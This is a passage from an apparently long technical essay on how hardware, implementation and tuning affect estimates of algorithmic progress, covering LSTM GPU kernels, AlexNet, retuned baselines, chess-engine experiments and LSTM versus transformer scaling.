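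An LSTM's speed on a given GPU also depends heavily on its implementation. *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs* (Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2016) starts with a plain implementation and improves it step by step on an NVIDIA M40. The plain version launches a separate kernel, or GPU program, for every small operation. The test network has four layers and a hidden size of 512, and runs with a batch size of 64.

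| Change, each added to the last | Time per layer and step | Speedup so far |
|---|---|---|
| Plain implementation | 777 µs | 1.0× |
| Merge multiplications that share an input | 400 µs | 1.9× |
| Run the W and R multiplications at the same time | 280 µs | 2.8× |
| Fuse the element-by-element operations into one kernel | 146 µs | 5.3× |
| Rearrange the weights in memory beforehand | 125 µs | 6.2× |
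| Multiply W by the inputs of two steps together | 119 µs | 6.5× |
| Work on several layers at once | 70 µs | 11.1× |

The last change works because the second layer can begin step 5 as soon as the first layer has finished it, while the first moves on to step 6. Such changes were needed because the matrices were small. Even the merged multiplication split into only 16 pieces, so at least a third of the M40's 24 processing units were idle.

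The plain code ran at about 0.4 trillion FLOPs per second, against a peak of 5.8 trillion. The optimized code did the same arithmetic in 70 microseconds, which is about 3.8 trillion FLOPs per second, or two-thirds of the peak. Someone who timed only the plain code and attributed its slowness to the architecture would have underestimated this network's speed by a factor of 11. Many programmers were already merging the multiplications in 2016, and the speedup over their code was closer to 6. The speedup was also smaller for networks with large batches or hidden states, which kept the GPU busy even without the optimizations.

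These changes went into cuDNN, the NVIDIA library that PyTorch and other machine-learning frameworks use. The optimised version still fetched R again at every step. *Persistent RNNs* (Diamos, 2016) instead kept the weights on the chip and sustained 2.8 trillion FLOPs per second on a TitanX with a batch of only 4. In the V100 estimate, keeping the weights on the chip would remove nearly all of the 9.4 microseconds of data movement and raise utilisation at a batch of 8 from 4% to about 10%.

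cuDNN later gained a similar mode, but NVIDIA lists restrictions. It works only with 16-bit numbers, and in the guide's example only up to a hidden size of 1,024. A researcher who faithfully keeps the 32-bit arithmetic of an old program thus loses the fast mode, and PyTorch, which chooses the mode automatically, offers no way to select it by hand.

*FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) introduced kernels that keep the recurrent weight matrix R on the chip and run up to 50 times as fast as a plain PyTorch loop on an H100. Automatically compiling the plain loop took minutes for sequences of just 64 steps and made the program only about twice as fast.

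The figure of 50 overstates the danger for an ordinary LSTM, because PyTorch's built-in version calls cuDNN. With one hidden state of 768 numbers and medium batches, cuDNN was two to three times as fast as the fastest FlashRNN kernel. But cuDNN supports only the standard LSTM, the simpler GRU, and two basic designs, so someone who re-runs an unusual recurrent network from the 1990s may have to use the plain loop. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, attributes the slowness of recurrent networks more to how efficiently software schedules the steps than to peak arithmetic speed.

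The built-in LSTM also learned less well than Pöppel and colleagues' own implementation, for reasons nobody has explained. They trained language models on 15 billion tokens with both, using the same architecture and initial weights. The built-in LSTM reached a perplexity of 25.8 and theirs reached 22.1, where lower perplexity means better text prediction.

Other researchers avoid the step-by-step computation. They treat the hidden states of all the steps as unknowns in one system of equations, guess them all, and correct the guesses together by Newton's method. The number of parallel stages in each round of corrections grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) reports training a GRU this way. Two versions of the method finished in 11 and 4 hours. The ordinary sequential run took more than 6 seconds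 per training step, and its plot covers 24 hours.

Danieli and colleagues report speedups of up to 665 times over plain sequential code on an A100, with three rounds of corrections. To keep the computation in each round manageable, they changed the LSTM by replacing R with a diagonal matrix, so the numbers in the hidden state no longer influence one another inside the layer. At about 7 billion parameters, a training step on H100s took 715 milliseconds with this modified LSTM and 520 with a transformer. This result is useful to engineers, but it is weak evidence about the 1997 method, which mixes those numbers at every step.

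### An LSTM and a transformer on two generations of GPU

Pöppel and colleagues also trained their language models on two sets of eight GPUs, A100s from 2020 and H100s from 2022. They took a small transformer and replaced its attention layers, which combine information from different positions, with LSTM layers. This gives all four runs of a crossed experiment:

| | A100s | H100s | Speedup from the machine |
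|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in LSTM | 6.6 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.5× |
| Transformer | 6.3 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.2× |
| Gain from the transformer | 1.05× | 1.55× | |

The interaction is about 1.5. A re-run on the A100s would have shown almost no difference in training time, while one on the next generation of chips would have shown a gain of 55%.

Part of this comes from the set-up. The H100 runs ran out of memory at the original batch size of 64 per GPU, so the experimenters processed two batches of 32 instead. An LSTM then has to go through all 1,024 steps twice for each update, which slows it much more than splitting the batch slows a transformer. One of the new LSTM implementations took longer on the H100s (9.6 hours) than on the A100s (7.7 hours).

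All the runs used the same amount of text, and none had to reach a performance threshold. The transformer ended with a perplexity of about 18, far better than either LSTM's. An LSTM would have needed more training or a larger network to match that, if it could at all, so the table understates the transformer's gain at equal perplexity.

### AlexNet and its two graphics cards

Convolutional networks apply small filters at every position of an image. They suit GPUs far better than LSTMs do, because the positions can be computed in parallel. Still, the hardware of 2012 shaped AlexNet's design. Each of Alex Krizhevsky's graphics cards had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so he split the network across two cards. Each card held half of the filters in every layer, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. In the other layers, a filter used only the half of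 the previous layer that was on its own card.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so AlexNet no longer needs to be split across two cards. The Computer History Museum released the original code in 2025, but anyone porting it to a modern framework has to decide whether to keep the split. Based on the layer sizes, the split network needs about 0.72 billion multiply-and-add operations per image. Connecting the two halves at every layer raises this to 1.14 billion, because each filter in the second, fourth and fifth layers then covers twice as many inputs. The version in PyTorch's image library uses a later single-card design with different numbers of filters, which needs 0.71 billion.

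Joining the halves in a re-run therefore adds 57% to AlexNet's arithmetic per image. This exaggerates progress since 2012 unless the extra connections let the network reach the threshold in fewer passes through the data. Keeping the split on one modern GPU gives the right FLOP count, but it breaks some large multiplications into smaller ones that the GPU may handle less efficiently.

### Depthwise convolutions

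Splitting a layer in two reduces arithmetic because each filter covers fewer inputs. A depthwise convolution splits the layer as far as possible, so each filter covers a single channel (one of the many maps that make up a layer). A 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels. Designers of neural networks for mobile phones adopted this pair of convolutions in the late 2010s to reduce FLOPs.

The V100's figures give a lower bound on the running time. Suppose a layer has 128 input channels and 128 output channels, each 56×56, with 3×3 filters, 16-bit numbers and a batch of 32 images. Suppose also that the GPU reads each layer's input from main memory once and writes its output once.

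| | FLOPs | Arithmetic at the peak rate | Data movement | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 3×3 | 29.6 billion | 237 µs | 57 µs | 237 µs |
| Depthwise 3×3 | 0.2 billion | 2 µs | 57 µs | 57 µs |
| 1×1 | 3.3 billion | 26 µs | 57 µs | 57 µs |

The depthwise pair needs 8.4 times fewer FLOPs than the standard convolution but is at best 2.1 times as fast. Utilisation in the depthwise layer cannot exceed about 3%. Real programs may do worse, since a filter that covers one channel leaves little for the matrix circuits to multiply. They may also do somewhat better if they keep the intermediate result on the chip.

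On a processor that can do no more than about four FLOPs in the time it takes to move one byte, arithmetic would limit the speed of all three layers, and the pair would be the full 8.4 times as fast. Moving from such a processor to the V100 gives an interaction of about 0.25. A modern re-run would therefore understate how much the pair helps on simpler hardware. A FLOP count would overstate the speedup on a V100, giving 8.4 times when at most 2.1 is possible.

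### A network from 1989 on a laptop

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rewrote the network in PyTorch and trained it on his laptop's CPU in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast.

When he tried an A100 GPU, training was slower than on the laptop. The network has only 9,760 parameters and needs about 64,000 multiply-and-add operations per image. If the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, training on one image takes about 0.4 million FLOPs. Even the older V100 could do that in 3 nanoseconds at its peak rate, and all of the training in half a millisecond. The 5-microsecond delay assumed for one LSTM step is more than 1,000 times as long as those 3 nanoseconds. The GPU could not make up for this delay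 by processing many images at once, because the program updated the weights after each image before starting the next.

Karpathy expected a further speedup of about 100 times from processing all 7,291 training images together on a GPU. But the network would then update its weights once per pass through the data instead of 7,291 times, and this different training method might need many more passes to learn as much. The factor of 3,000 is much closer to the speedup of the 1989 method itself.

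Even the laptop version differed from the original. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank images from a later collection. He also had to guess some of the connections and initial settings, and he used a simpler procedure for adjusting the weights (the optimiser). His network misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with the 5.00% LeCun and colleagues reported.

He then added modern techniques in stages. A modern loss function eliminated the errors on the training images but raised the test error slightly, to 4.38%. A newer optimiser cut it to 3.59%, and training on slightly shifted copies of the images cut it to 2.19%. He then switched to a simpler activation function and added dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, and the error fell to 1.59%. The changes reduced the mistakes from 82 to 32 out of 2,007 digits without changing the number of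 parameters.

The improved version needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, and Karpathy estimated that it would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. This estimate stands in for the missing run of the new method on the old machine, and it assumes an interaction of 1. The assumption is reasonable because the two versions are similar in size and structure. The experiment does not provide a compute-equivalent gain, because Karpathy did not report how soon the improved version reached the old error rate.

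Karpathy also tried a more modern architecture under the 1989 constraints, a tiny vision transformer with about the same number of parameters and FLOPs, but it could not match the convolutional network. The test applied the old limits on model size and computation, but did not use an old machine. He noted that several other later inventions, such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers, matter mainly in much larger networks. Some of today's architectures might therefore have been of no use in 1989, before computers became more powerful.

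### Do newer chips suit the methods that won?

Hooker argues that mismatches between algorithms and the available hardware have shaped which ideas survive. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had the main components by the end of the 1980s, including the training procedure and convolutional layers, but ordinary processors were slow at large matrix multiplications because they couldn't get data from memory fast enough. Progress came after researchers started using GPUs, which were originally developed for graphics. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

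She also argues that because a chip takes two to three years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, manufacturers build for methods that already have a market. They chose to optimize for matrix multiplication, which makes it more expensive to use methods that rely on other operations. One of her examples is the capsule network, an image-recognition design whose unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on accelerators. If she is right, each new generation of chips fits the successful methods more closely, and re-runs on the newest chips will increasingly exaggerate how much better those methods were to begin with.

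The A100 and H100 results point in this direction, but two chips and a change of batch size are weak evidence for a trend. The convolution estimate points the other way, because chips built for matrix multiplication run AlexNet's large, dense layers well and the newer depthwise convolutions poorly.

Later chips and software can also make a neglected method run faster. Hooker discusses pruning, which removes unneeded connections from a network and leaves irregular gaps that accelerators of the time could not exploit. She expected the next few generations of chips to correct this, and the first products with some support for such gaps were already on sale in 2020. Appleyard and colleagues made an LSTM run 11 times faster on the same GPU by changing only the software.

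Transformers also outperformed LSTMs for reasons other than speed. When Pöppel and colleagues trained both on the same text, which takes speed out of the comparison, the transformer still predicted text much better. Mishra and colleagues found that a transformer also beat a GRU, but by a smaller margin. At about 410 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 23.3 on Wikipedia text, compared with 25.8 for the GRU.

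But hardware may have contributed to that gap too. Mishra and colleagues attribute the weakness of older recurrent networks mainly to their small hidden states. In an ordinary recurrent network, R grows with the square of the hidden state's size, so enlarging the state eventually makes R too big for the fast memory of a single GPU processing unit. They arranged the hidden state as a matrix instead, which made it about 60 times as large with nearly the same number of parameters. This arrangement also gives the GPU's matrix circuits full blocks to work on at any batch size, though each step needs more FLOPs. The resulting network still processes its input one step at a time, and its perplexity was 22.9, slightly better than the transformer's.

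## What a modern re-run adds to an old method

A re-run can also make an old method look better than it was, and later progress look smaller, because today's researchers have tools, data and know-how that the original designers lacked.

### What comes with the tools

According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), AlexNet took several months to build in 2012 but needs only a dozen lines of code in a modern framework. Those lines rely on libraries that other people have spent years improving, and they may not build quite the original network. ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, is still a common baseline, but in some blocks PyTorch's version shrinks the image in a different layer than the original did. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) lists an ImageNet accuracy of 75.3% for the original and 76.1% for PyTorch's version. Both training recipes use 90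 passes through the data, batches of 256 images and the same initial learning rate.

Modern compilers also make old source code run faster, and porting an old program, such as a SAT solver, to a current system can change the program further.

Larger memory allows settings that used to be impossible. AlexNet had to fit on two GPUs with 3 gigabytes each, while the best new recipe for ResNet-50 uses about 22 gigabytes on each of four GPUs and processes 2,048 images at a time.

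More data also changes which settings work best. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on a strong 2017 recipe but left out dropout, which improved the results. They had so much web text that overfitting was no longer a concern. Better training schedules also help old networks, and so do better optimisers, as in Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 digit reader.

Finally, researchers today have enough compute to search for good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. This search can greatly change the result.

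### Retuned LSTMs

By 2017, several newer recurrent networks had beaten the LSTM in published tests of text prediction. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, checked whether the newer designs were better or just better tuned. They compared the LSTM with two designs from 2016: the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, which was found by automated search.

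They tuned all three with Google Vizier, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to try. It adjusted the learning rate, several dropout rates, weight decay (which keeps the weights small) and the share of parameters used to represent words. For one four-layer LSTM, this took about 1,500 trials. Trying five values for each of its six settings in every combination would have taken 5⁶ = 15,625 trials. (The paper has 6⁵, or nearly 8,000, which appears to be a slip.)

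The tests used three text datasets: Penn Treebank, Wikitext-2 (about twice as large), and Enwik8. The table gives perplexity for the first two and bits per character for Enwik8, where the networks predict single characters. Lower is better for both measures. The Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 networks have 24 to 28 million parameters, and the Enwik8 networks have 46 million.

| | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned | Enwik8, retuned |
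|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 1.30 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 1.30 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 1.33 |

On Penn Treebank, the LSTM went from last place to first. Retuning improved its perplexity by 10.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the RHN and 4.3 for NAS. Melis and colleagues judged from repeated runs that a difference of 1.0 was reliable. They suggest that the RHN gained less because its designers had already tuned it thoroughly, which is almost unavoidable when developing a new method. On Enwik8, the LSTM only tied with the RHN, and the published RHN had done better, reaching 1.27 bits per character with about ten times as many passes through the data.

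Using settings tuned on another dataset can also put a method at a disadvantage. With the settings that were best for Penn Treebank, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2. Tuning it on Wikitext-2 reduced this to 65.9.

The retuned LSTM, however, used techniques developed after the LSTM was introduced in 1997: an optimiser from 2014, a form of dropout from 2016, and a single table of word representations for both input and output, also from the 2010s. Without the newer dropout, the best LSTM's perplexity on Penn Treebank rose from 58.3 to 64.5, and without the shared table it rose to 63.2. So the study shows that researchers in 2016 underrated the LSTM design, but not that anyone could have reached 58.3 in 1997.

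### One image classifier under several recipes

Wightman and colleagues kept ResNet-50's architecture and changed only the training. Their recipes, A1 to A3, use a newer optimiser, lower the learning rate gradually instead of in steps, and distort and blend the training images more heavily.

| Recipe | Passes through the data | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch | 90 | 76.1% |
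| A3 | 100, on smaller images | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 80.4% |

A1 takes 110 hours on four V100s, so some of its advantage comes from extra computation. But the recipe also matters without it. A3 trains on images 160 pixels wide instead of 224, so each pass needs about half the arithmetic, and 100 passes need as much as 51 at full size. That is 57% of the arithmetic in the PyTorch recipe, yet A3's accuracy is two points higher. Re-running ResNet-50 with A3 and treating the result as the 2015 method's would therefore understate later progress by a factor of about 1.8 or more.

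The new recipes did not help every network. With A1, the larger ResNet-152 improved from 78.3% to 82.0%. But EfficientNet-B0, a small network from 2019, went from 77.1% to 77.0%, and a large image transformer fell from 81.8% to 80.4%. Training every network with the same modern recipe can therefore favour some architectures over others.

### Three ways to specify the old method

Someone who re-runs an old method can keep its original recipe, give the old design modern tuning, or put equal effort into tuning the old and new methods. The choice can decide which one wins. Wightman and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, an image transformer about five years newer with a similar number of parameters, provide an example:

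| Choice | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Gain from DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe for each | 75.3% | 79.8% | 4.5 points |
| Modern tuning for ResNet-50 only | 79.9% | 79.8% | −0.1 points |
| Equal tuning effort for both | 79.9% | 80.4% | 0.5 points |

For the last row, the researchers worked hard to find the best recipe for each network, with 300 passes and the same batch size. Repeating a training run with different random numbers typically changes accuracy by about 0.1 points, so the middle row is effectively a tie.

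Keeping the original recipes shows how much image classification improved over those years through advances in both training and architecture. The 4.5 points also include the benefit of a longer training run, so they don't measure better methods alone. Modern tuning for ResNet-50 alone shows that reaching the published DeiT-S result did not require a new architecture. Equal tuning shows what the new architecture adds once both networks have good recipes.

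Training ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with the same recipe does not tune them equally. ResNet-50 wins by 0.3 points with the recipe developed for it, but loses by 1.2 points with the one developed for DeiT-S.

Research on networks that process graphs, such as molecules, has the same problem. *Position* (2025), a critique of benchmarks in that field, re-ran an older graph network whose published error on a molecular dataset was about 0.12, while newer graph transformers commonly had errors below 0.09. With current training practice and extra input features that some of the transformers also use, the older network's error fell to 0.0898. The transformers did not get the same extra tuning, so this too shows only what the old design can do now. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed included at least one result significantly worse than one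 another paper had already recorded for the same method.

Equal effort is hard to define because two methods rarely have the same settings. Amos (2026), in *From 80× to 385×*, turned it into a written rule for comparing two GPU programs that arrange documents on a map by similarity. If a change sped up one program and had a counterpart in the other, he had to try it there before reporting either result. The baseline became two to three times as fast and beat the other program on the smallest map. Testing changes one at a time would have left the baseline 1.7 times slower than its best.

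The lead of Amos's new program over one from his earlier work grew from about 80-fold to 385-fold. The increase came entirely from his improvements to the new program, since he did not retune the earlier one.

Even an old method's original recipe can be tuned for a different goal from its rival's. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet's designers optimised it for the accuracy that became the threshold, while the designers of later networks aimed for the best final accuracy. Tuning the later networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly could only have increased the measured progress. They first considered what an elite team in 2012 could have achieved with far more compute, but nobody can observe that. The closest substitute they could think of was to have talented physicists and mathematicians unfamiliar with modern machine learning work on the problems without access to modern results,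 which would be very expensive.

### How much of a speedup can come from tuning

In the late 2000s, many papers reported that GPUs ran programs 10 to 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), using 14 kernels, short programs that do the core work of larger ones. They optimised most of the kernels separately for an Intel Core i7-960 and an NVIDIA GTX280, and used the best available code for the rest. On average, the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast by the geometric mean, or about 3.6 times as fast by the arithmetic mean.

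| Kernel | Earlier claim for GPUs | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation (lattice Boltzmann) | 114× | 5× |
| Monte Carlo option pricing | 50× | 1.8× |
| Sparse matrix times vector | 50× | 1.9× |
| Fourier transform | 40× | 3× |
| Histogram | 40× | 1.8× |

The other nine kernels were dense matrix multiplication, convolution, scaling and adding vectors, a physics constraint solver, collision detection, radix sort, ray casting, tree search and an image-smoothing filter. The GPU was about 15 times as fast at collision detection, where it could use its graphics circuits, but it was slower than the Intel processor at sorting and constraint solving.

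Much of the change came from using the CPU properly. Running on all four cores made most kernels three to four times as fast. Arranging the work to fit in the cache sped up sorting and tree search by another three to five times. After tuning, memory bandwidth limited the fluid simulation on both processors, and the GPU had four to five times as much bandwidth as the CPU.

Tuning may not explain the whole drop from 114 to 5, because Lee and colleagues worked for Intel, which had an interest in the outcome, and some earlier studies had used weaker processors. However, Lee and colleagues left out the time needed to move data to and from the GPU, which favours the GPU.

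Their experiment compares machines, but the same mistake can distort an estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a simulation now runs 1,000 times as fast as it once did. Attributing a factor of 114 to the new hardware leaves a factor of only about 9 for better algorithms. If the hardware's true factor is 5, better algorithms account for a factor of 200.

More recent studies have found weak baselines in AI research too. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for training language models, and papers on newer optimisers often report speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over it. Many of these papers used AdamW settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a small model train up to twice as fast.

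They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers, changing one setting at a time until no further change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, and used the results to estimate the settings for larger models. None of the other optimisers was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the best were only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

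Another group ranked the optimisers differently, and Wen and colleagues think this was largely because of hardware. They needed large batches to keep their 128 accelerators busy, while the other group, which appears to have used one to eight GPUs, trained with small batches. Which optimisers do well depends on batch size, so even a carefully tuned comparison can depend on the machine used for tuning.

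In *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, Yang and Wang (2026) corrected a single speedup in several steps. The task was to decide where to place material so that a structure is as stiff as possible. The published times implied that a neural network was 134 times as fast as a classical program. Running both on one workstation reduced the ratio to 78.6. A more efficient version of the same classical algorithm reduced it to 18.6, and stopping the classical program once its design was as good as the network's reduced it to 3.47. Yang and Wang picked that stopping point after seeing the results, so the last figure is the classical program's best case.

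The correction affected some methods more than others. A second neural method was slower than the efficient classical program at equal quality. Of six more methods, two kept their advantage, one lost most of it, one lost all of it, and two could not be compared fairly.

### Does tuning knowledge count as progress?

One objection to retuning old methods is that learning how to train a network is as much a discovery as designing one. Gundlach and colleagues take this view and define an algorithm to include optimisers and learning-rate schedules as well as architecture. By that definition, ResNet-50 with the A1 recipe is an algorithm from 2021, even though its architecture dates from 2015.

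The objection is right when the goal is to measure total progress, and it is a reason to keep the old method's original recipe. In the ResNet-50 example, a researcher who retuned only the old network would conclude that nothing had improved, even though better training had raised that network's accuracy by 4.6 points.

But some of the gain from tuning doesn't come from new knowledge. The 1,500 trials behind one of Melis and colleagues' LSTMs were practical because computers had become cheap, so part of that gain belongs to hardware. Vizier also needed fewer trials than a full grid, which is an algorithmic gain. Researchers could have found a better learning rate for AdamW in 2020 by trying a few more values, so a speedup over the untuned version partly reflects insufficient tuning at the time.

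It therefore helps to check when each improvement became available. Yang and Wang built their classical programs only from components that were already public when the competing neural methods appeared, so their faster baselines are a fair correction to the original comparisons. The retuned LSTM is likewise a reasonable baseline for the networks of 2016, since the newer dropout and the shared word table were available by then. But using it to represent the LSTM of 1997 would hide almost twenty years of progress in training.

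## Old methods judged at today's scale

In the comparisons so far, the task stayed the same when the machine changed. In practice, people use bigger machines for bigger tasks. For example, a chess program searches more positions before each move, and a language model trains on more text. An old method re-run at today's scale therefore has to produce a result its designers never aimed for. This alone can change the measured gain, even if the old program makes full use of the modern processor.

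### Christiano's two matches

Chess programs, or engines, have a long history and a common measure of strength, the Elo rating. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano thought that public data were enough to separate better software from bigger computers, but not to measure his third factor, software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He therefore proposed two matches and offered $10,000 for a clean, convincing version:

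- Run the old engine on its native hardware, and find out how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
- Run the new engine on its native hardware, and find out how much compute the old engine needs to match it.

For example, he supposed that the new engine could win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware to win. The gain would then be a factor of 100 in the first match and 10,000 in the second. The first figure measures better software at the level of play the old engine was built for. The second also includes adaptation to bigger computers, which would account for the remaining factor of 100.

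That factor resembles the interaction, but the interaction compares two machines at the same performance threshold, while the two matches use different thresholds. The threshold in the first match is the strength of the old engine on the old computer, and in the second it is the much greater strength of the new engine on the new computer. If the new engine needed a hundredth of the old engine's compute at every level of play, both matches would give 100.

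### A 2016 engine on simulated old computers

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already run something close to the first match. He used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines of 2016, and simulated old computers by limiting how many positions it could search. He matched each limit to an old processor by its instructions per second, and had the engine play slower copies of itself and a series of older engines. At the speed of a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 played at 2,850 Elo, about the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips.

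A year later, Hippke repeated the experiment more carefully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). He started from a published rating of 3,302 for Stockfish 8 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor, where it searched about 17.5 million positions per move. He then halved the engine's thinking time twelve times, and at each step had it play a copy of itself with half as much time. The table shows every second step.

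| Positions per move | Elo | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 34 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 536 |

He connected these figures to old computers by looking up how fast Stockfish 8 runs on them. It searches 127,000 positions per second on a Pentium III from 1999, 6,200 on a Pentium from 1995 and 1,000 on a 386 from 1989. On a good processor from 2021, it searches 71 million.

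On this basis, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer in 1997. The engines of the time did not reach it until about 2006, so better software gained as much as roughly ten years of hardware progress. The 1997 date is uncertain by several years. According to the table, Kasparov's level takes about 80,000 positions per move. The 1995 Pentium could search that many in 13 seconds, so the date depends on the time allowed per move. Hippke puts the error in matching speeds to years at a factor of a few for most of the period.

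Extra compute helps a strong engine much less than a weak one. Cutting compute to an eighth lowers the rating by 62 Elo points at the top of Hippke's range and by 813 at the bottom. Any division of Elo points between hardware and software therefore depends on where the comparison starts. It also depends on the engine, because the returns for another engine, Houdini 3, diminished only at about four times as many positions per move.

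The steep drop at the bottom may be partly due to how developers tune Stockfish. According to Hippke, they test new versions in fast games with a few million positions per move, and nobody tunes for much smaller searches. He thinks adapting Stockfish to old hardware might make it a few times as fast there. If so, running it unchanged understates how much better a modern engine written for a 1997 computer could be.

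### An old engine on a new computer

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke set Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on the same modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it is weaker but not by how much. Hippke expected about one draw in 2,199 games, based on published ratings that list Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium. At that rate, collecting ten draws would have taken about 15 days of computing.

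He then examined a smaller gap, between Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021). Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. Over those eight years, the speed of a good processor costing under $1,000 rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions per second. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points.

Hardware's share of the progress depends on how the total gap is measured. Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 3 by 379 points in a rating list that covers many engines, but by 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests of one version against another. Hippke therefore attributes 30 to 50% of the progress to hardware and the rest to software. The 189 points credited to hardware appear to come from games between Stockfish versions, which would make 631 the matching total and 30% the more consistent figure.

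Measuring the split in compute avoids having to choose between rating scales. The software factor of 32 and the hardware factor of 8 multiply to 256, or eight doublings. Software accounts for five of these and hardware for three, or 37.5%. This split uses only one of Christiano's two matches. The other would measure how little compute Stockfish 13 needs to equal Stockfish 3 at the older engine's own level, and without that figure the adaptation factor for this pair remains unknown. Hippke also tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

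### Memory, self-play and knowledge from training

The inflation in games between related engines also affects the Stockfish 8 experiment, because Hippke estimated each drop in the table by having the engine play itself. If such games exaggerate the difference between a fast copy and a slow one, Stockfish 8 was stronger on old computers than the table suggests and would have reached Kasparov's level on even older hardware.

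In the 2020 experiment, Hippke reduced the compute but kept the memory constant, which favours the modern engine if real computers of the period had less memory. Christiano wanted the new engine to have only as much memory as the old machine. Engines use memory mainly for a table of positions they have already examined, and Hippke estimates that the table's size changes Stockfish's strength by only a few Elo points. The effect may be small on slow machines because an engine that searches few positions fills only a small table. Consistent with this, the Stockfish developers recommend a table of 16 megabytes for games of 10 seconds, 64 for one minute and 192 for three minutes.

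Chess engines that use neural networks are harder to run on old computers. Stockfish has used a small network to judge positions since version 12. One commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that this version needs more memory than a 1997 computer had. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a larger network, loses more strength than Stockfish 8 on slow processors. Hippke estimated it would need about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium.

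Such networks also contain the results of earlier computation. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables if producing them took more compute than the old engine's developers could have afforded, because otherwise hardware progress would be mistaken for better ideas. Another commenter applied the same reasoning to the board game Go. KataGo reaches a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, and older programs cannot reach that level even on large clusters, so the second match has no finite answer. But KataGo's strength comes from training that nobody could have afforded twenty years ago, so counting only the compute it uses during a game overstates software progress.

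### LSTMs and transformers at several budgets

Training compute is easier to vary than hardware age. Gundlach and colleagues trained many small LSTMs and transformers to find out which changes explained an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms had improved 22,000-fold. The LSTMs had about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and the transformers 1.6 to 29 million. They trained all the models on the same web-text dataset, with 40 tokens per parameter. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and fitted a rule for choosing the rate at other sizes.

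Performance was measured by loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity. To reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of 200), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4 (a perplexity of 81), it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute researchers used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore varies about tenfold with the compute budget, although neither method changes.

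By contrast, the advantage from later improvements to the transformer hardly changed with scale. The experimenters also trained a "retro" transformer, reversing four changes that researchers had made since 2017. It needed only about 1.3 times as much compute as the modern version.

### Why the gain grows with compute

In the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, the loss follows a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

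Here C is the training compute in FLOPs, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The LSTM has A = 39.7 and an exponent α = 0.067, while the transformer has A = 86.2 and α = 0.093.

Because the transformer has the larger exponent, it needs a smaller increase in compute for each further improvement. To cut the avoidable part of the loss by 10%, an LSTM needs 4.8 times as much compute and a transformer needs 3.1 times as much. Each such cut therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by 4.8 / 3.1, or about 1.55.

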